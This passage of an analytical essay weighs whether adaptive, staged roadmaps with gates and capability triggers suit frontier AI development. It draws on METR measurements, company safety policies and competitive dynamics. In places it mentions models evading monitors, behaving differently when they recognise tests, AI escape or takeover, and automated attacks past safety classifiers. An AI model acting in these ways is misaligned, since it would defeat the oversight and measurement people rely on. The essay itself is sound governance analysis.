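The lack of technical standards was one of the main reasons. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and to allow human oversight, for example, but companies need standards to know what that means in practice. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on business.

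In November 2025 the Commission proposed a more flexible rule. The duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

The Commission's version was closer to a gate, because the duties would have depended on whether companies had the means to comply. It would have given companies that help write the standards a reason to delay them, although the final dates limited how much they could gain. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice.

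This delay happened mostly because the standards organisations had not finished their work, not because anyone had found the duties unnecessary or technically impossible. It is also a warning for the more ambitious plans. Europe's experts could not agree in time on how to check systems that companies already sell, and agreeing on how to check a superintelligence would be far harder.

### Paying for a possible technique

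Governments can also pay researchers to look for the missing technique. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began doing this in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on the idea that mathematical proof could provide stronger assurance than testing.

Researchers would first describe the relevant part of the world in a mathematical model and state which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI would then propose an action, such as a way to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" system would allow the action only if there was a proof that its risk, according to the model, was below an agreed limit. ARIA's original plan divided the work into mathematical tools, AI systems that could use them, and trials in practical fields.

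If this worked, people could check the proof instead of trusting the AI that proposed the action. That would help with Plan A's problem of getting honest work from AIs that may be misaligned. The idea also resembles Alexander's hope for AI that researchers can prove things about.

The weak point is the model of the world. A proof might show that a plan for the electricity grid can't overload any power line, but if the model leaves out the effect of hot weather on the lines, the plan could still cause a blackout. Engineers understand power grids well enough to correct many such mistakes, but it would be much harder to write down everything that matters when an AI gives political advice or designs its own successor. Success on the grid would therefore be only weak evidence that the technique could make a superintelligence safe.

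## Do such roadmaps suit frontier AI?

Staged planning suits some programmes better than others. *One Step at a Time*, a National Research Council report, sets out twelve questions to tell them apart, and says adaptive staging is likely to be the better choice when most of the answers are yes. It answers yes to all twelve for nuclear waste repositories, to seven for the International Space Station and to only two for Apollo. It does not weight the questions, because any weights would be subjective and might differ from case to case.

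### The twelve questions

For frontier AI, reasonable answers are:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the project unprecedented? | Yes | Nobody has overseen AI that is more capable than people. |
| 2. Is the goal controversial? | Yes | Some companies want to build superintelligence, and some researchers want governments to forbid it. |
| 3. Are the methods controversial? | Yes | Researchers disagree about whether to use AIs for alignment research. |
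| 4. Are there significant uncertainties? | Yes | The field has no satisfactory theory of generalization. |
| 5. Are the consequences of each action uncertain? | Yes | Developers can't reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. |
| 6. Do consequences appear slowly? | Partly | A break-in comes to light within days or weeks, but a hidden flaw in a model's goals could last much longer. |
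| 7. Are the risks high? | Yes | They include losing control of AI altogether. |
| 8. Is money limited? | No | The leading companies can raise enormous sums. |
| 9. Is action required, but without an immediate crisis? | Disputed | People disagree about whether this is already an emergency. |
| 10. Do people distrust those responsible? | Yes | The critics include the companies' own researchers. |
| 11. Does the public expect a say? | Unclear | Residents oppose local data centres, but that says little about training decisions. |
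| 12. Are the institutions unstable? | Yes | Companies and governments have rewritten or revoked several AI policies since 2023. |

The answer to eight of these questions is clearly yes, one more than for the Space Station, so frontier AI is a good candidate for adaptive staging by the committee's rule. It fits best on the first five questions. A linear planner has to predict which action will produce which result, and nobody can do that for a training run that might give a model unexpected abilities.

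Such roadmaps are a poor fit for frontier AI when it comes to money. The committee asked about money because a programme with little of it can't afford an expensive dead end. AI companies can afford several, so they can realistically pursue parallel paths, and they are more likely to run out of time than money.

The ninth question is the hardest. The committee made an exception for emergencies, such as a military threat or an imminent environmental disaster. It thought "command and control" might be necessary if doing nothing seemed more dangerous than doing the wrong thing, even at the risk of choosing a bad strategy and alienating the public.

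People on opposite sides of the AI debate make arguments that would fit this exception. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said "We can't pause", arguing that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose views the blogger thezvi summarises in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Both describe an emergency, but they disagree about whether to hurry or pause. People would need to agree on which danger is closer before they could use the exception to settle the matter.

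A high score doesn't guarantee success either. The council adds two conditions, public trust and "institutional constancy", meaning that an organisation keeps its word when its managers change. An adaptive programme needs some trust from the start because its end point is open. AI companies have a poor record of constancy. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after ten months, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than two and a half years. Distrust and unstable institutions are reasons to choose adaptive staging, but they also make it harder to carry out. The committee thought that without trust a linear plan might do even worse than an adaptive one in the long run.

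### Speed

A review is of little use if the system has changed drastically by the time reviewers meet. If a measured ability doubles every D months and reviews happen every R months, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) between reviews.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months (89 days). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

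| Time between reviews | Growth if D is 3 months | Growth if D is 4 months | Growth if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 4,096 times | 512 times | 35 times |

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. That seems manageable, but the three-year cycle Sweden uses for nuclear waste research would be far too slow.

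However, the formula shows how quickly evidence goes out of date, not how much harm a system could do. A model that can work alone for two days isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can work for one day. The danger might hardly change for several doublings of task length and then rise sharply when models learn to evade their monitors. Better safeguards might also reduce it.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do inside AI companies. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

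The same company's data look less reassuring at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a later update in the series that began in September, estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. This higher success rate on tasks twice as long implies that the task length agents could handle at that level of reliability doubled in less than seven months. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that fast growth isn't confined to benchmarks.

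Growth may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that benchmark scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a doubling time of four months fell to two, growth between six-monthly reviews would be 8-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

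### Reviews started by capability triggers

Capability triggers avoid part of this problem but, like the trigger for replacing a sea wall, must leave enough time to respond. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare safeguards and the relevant ability doubles every four months. The trigger must be at about 35% of the dangerous level (1 ÷ 2.8). If the doubling time falls to two months, the model will reach the dangerous level three months after the trigger, and the safeguards will be three months late.

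Triggers also depend on measuring the level accurately, which is harder than measuring its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, that error would set off a trigger almost five months early or late.

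Anthropic has already had trouble telling whether a trigger had been reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" too.

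Developers can therefore still use a roadmap when AI advances quickly, but they can't rely on infrequent scheduled reviews. They could review the roadmap briefly before each large training run and fully whenever a measured ability doubles, which at present would mean about three full reviews a year. They could also agree to treat a threshold as crossed whenever they can't rule out that it has been, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

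The reviews would still take time. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An ability that doubles every four months grows by more than half in that time. Evaluators probably need to be at the company permanently, because it may have newer models by the time a visiting team reports.

### Competition

A careful developer may also have no time to wait for a review. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. A simple version gives one developer these scores, where higher is better:

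| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 2 | 4 |
| Developer stops | 1 | 3 |

The developer scores one point more by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had stopped.

These scores leave out the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. Suppose a disaster gives each developer a score of −20 and has a 20% chance of happening if both continue. Each developer's expected score is then −2.4 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20). If one stops and this reduces the chance to 15%, its expected score is −2.15, slightly better than if it had continued. If stopping doesn't change the chance, its expected score is −3.2, which is worse. So a lone pause may make sense for a developer that accounts for a large share of the total risk, but not for one whose rivals would quickly do the same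 dangerous thing.

The usual remedy is for each company to promise to slow down if the others do. This may be more realistic than it was a year ago. By the time Axios reported on the dilemma, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system that could slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

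Endorsing a slowdown is easy, though. A conditional promise works only if each company can check what the others are doing, and competition makes that harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made the findings harder to check but thought the alternative was worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

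His reasoning is plausible, because an explanation of what had doubled one company's speed would help its competitors. But withholding the evidence also prevents outsiders from auditing decisions, so competition can damage a roadmap even if nobody ever has to pause. Letting evaluators see everything but publish only their verdict would partly solve this, provided people trust them.

### Steps that nobody can undo

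Frontier AI fits badly with reversibility, one of the seven attributes of adaptive staging. A waste canister stays where it is put, so a crew can lift it out later. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with a copy can run or change. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy.

But many steps in AI development are still reversible. A company can stop a training run, cut off an agent's internet access or withdraw a model that customers use through the company's servers. So the most demanding gates belong before the few steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights.

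Theft is harder to handle because the developer doesn't choose when it happens. If thieves have a 1% chance each month of copying a model's weights, their chance of success within three years is about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). Pausing training doesn't reduce this risk, because the weights already exist. The developer therefore needs to have security in place before it trains a dangerous model, and a gate that only blocks the model's release comes too late.

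Going back can also become too expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in shares. A long government-ordered stop might therefore cause large losses for millions of savers, and ordering one becomes harder as people invest more. Models with published weights are also catching up with the leading ones. If they are a year behind, for example, a company that discovers a dangerous ability has about a year before that ability is available to everyone.

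An adaptive roadmap for AI can therefore be only partly reversible. It should list the permanent steps and require much stronger evidence for them.

### Tests that run out of range

All these gates and triggers depend on measurements, which are getting worse in some ways as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that comparing AI with people takes a long time. Timing someone on a month-long task takes at least a month, during which an ability that doubles every four months grows by about a fifth. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the others.

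OpenAI has proposed another measure that companies could share, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It takes little compute to calculate and has no obvious upper limit of difficulty. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers only the first phase of training, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide up text differently. OpenAI made little progress by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the improvement in that period came from later phases of training, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would not have detected it.

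Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Repeating tests helps little if they all share that flaw, as the earlier arithmetic of fallible gates shows. Established methods for managing risk don't solve these problems. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that some new safety practices may undermine established ones.

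More work can reduce some measurement problems. When METR added longer tasks, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Access to unreleased models also helps. Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes them. As thezvi explains, observers who look only at published models can argue that Anthropic made one big jump and then returned to its old pace.

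Poor measurement is also a problem for every alternative to a roadmap. A government that halts AI development needs to know when it is safe to resume, and a company that continues at full speed needs to know when it is in danger. Poor measurement is therefore a good reason to distrust precise thresholds and leave wide margins, but it only weakly supports having no plan.

### A licence to continue

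The last objection, a political one, is that a company with a roadmap can present each completed stage as progress and keep scaling even though nobody has found the missing technique. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to solve it. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported that he was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly.

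Reviewing stages one at a time can hide a large total risk. If reviewers accept a 5% chance of disaster at each of ten stages, they accept about a 40% chance overall (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though no one approved that figure. The National Research Council wanted its safety case to prevent this drift. To keep the total below 10%, reviewers would have to limit each stage's risk to about 1%.

A roadmap can meet this objection if it lists the missing technique and sets a point the programme may not pass without it. The programme should stop there by default, so that the company has to produce evidence to continue. The roadmap should also set a limit on total risk, so that reviewers can't approve a series of small increases that together exceed it.

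No company has published a roadmap that clearly does all this. Anthropic's roadmap has no deadline for any result in alignment research, and OpenAI's new safety cases apply to individual training runs. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of existing roadmaps. It is less persuasive against roadmaps in general, because a company without one can also keep scaling, and outsiders then have no stated goals to hold it to.

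### What makes AI easier to stage

AI developers get feedback more quickly than managers of waste repositories and fusion machines. OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses in its defences within 11 days in September, whereas ITER's members will have waited 33 years for their most important experiments. Fast feedback lets developers try many safety methods on current models, although methods that work on those models may not work on much more capable ones.

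The small number of leading developers also helps, as it did with CFCs. A few companies could agree on shared gates without waiting for the whole industry. This advantage will shrink if models with published weights keep catching up.

The third possible advantage is that a better model might help to find the missing alignment technique. This is unique to AI, since a better waste canister can't help to design the next one.

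### Can AI do the missing research?

OpenAI and METR have measured how well AI does research, though mostly research on AI in general. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

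METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae also reports METR's warning that its main index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

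That limitation matters more for alignment than for most research. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research, which needs better tests and has to weigh arguments that no computer can check automatically.

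AI has done better on safety work that has a clear score. Anthropic's automated system found ways past the company's classifiers that matched or beat the best human attempts. This is probably because developers can train models by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer. Training models to choose research directions this way is much harder, because a choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

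So AI could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. Suppose 90% of capability research is easy to check, but only 50% of alignment research is, and AI makes the checkable part ten times as fast. Capability research would then take 19% as long as before (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10), making it 5.3 times as fast. Alignment research would take 55% as long (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), making it only 1.8 times as fast.

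These percentages are invented, and developers could offset the difference by devoting more AI labour to safety or slowing capability research. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. This increase in effort doesn't show how much closer the company is to a technique.

### Where people disagree

Most participants in the debate take one of four positions on roadmaps, and some take more than one:

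| Position | Who supports it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in stages | OpenAI and Anthropic, in their current policies | Gates catch dangers in time, and researchers find the technique along the way. |
| Slow down jointly | Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the petition's signatories | Rivals, including China, would agree and could check each other. |
| Halt until the technique exists | Scher and colleagues and, in a looser form, Christiano | AIs would become too dangerous before they became trustworthy alignment researchers. |
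| Make no roadmap | Few people openly, though Naam's criticism of forecasts supports part of the case | Nobody can predict AI progress well enough to plan stages. |

The companies are in the first row because of what they do, but their leaders say they would prefer the second. Sam Altman told reporters that pacing development was in everyone's interest. The two positions differ mostly over how other people will behave. Bessent says China won't pause, while the petition's signatories think an international agreement is worth attempting. Neither side can know who is right until governments negotiate seriously.

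Supporters of a halt and the companies disagree about whether AIs will be able to do reliable alignment research before they can escape human control. If so, it makes sense to continue carefully and use them for that research. Otherwise, each further stage adds risk and brings little help. METR's results on judgement give some support to the view that the ability to escape will come first, since models improved fastest on the work that matters least for the missing technique. But these results describe the models of late 2026, and the next ones may be better at judgement.

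Christiano and Naam disagree about how close the danger is. Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, while Naam thinks that data from real work show much slower growth. They could both be partly right, because agents that fail half the time may speed up a company's research considerably if it can run thousands of them and discard the failures.

The case against any roadmap rests on the poor record of forecasts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi. Naam thinks other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction.

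Errors in both directions are a good argument against a roadmap that depends on dates, but a much weaker one against a roadmap that can change. thezvi wants a plan that would work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Capability triggers can be part of such a plan, because a company can prepare for a threshold without knowing when its models will reach it.
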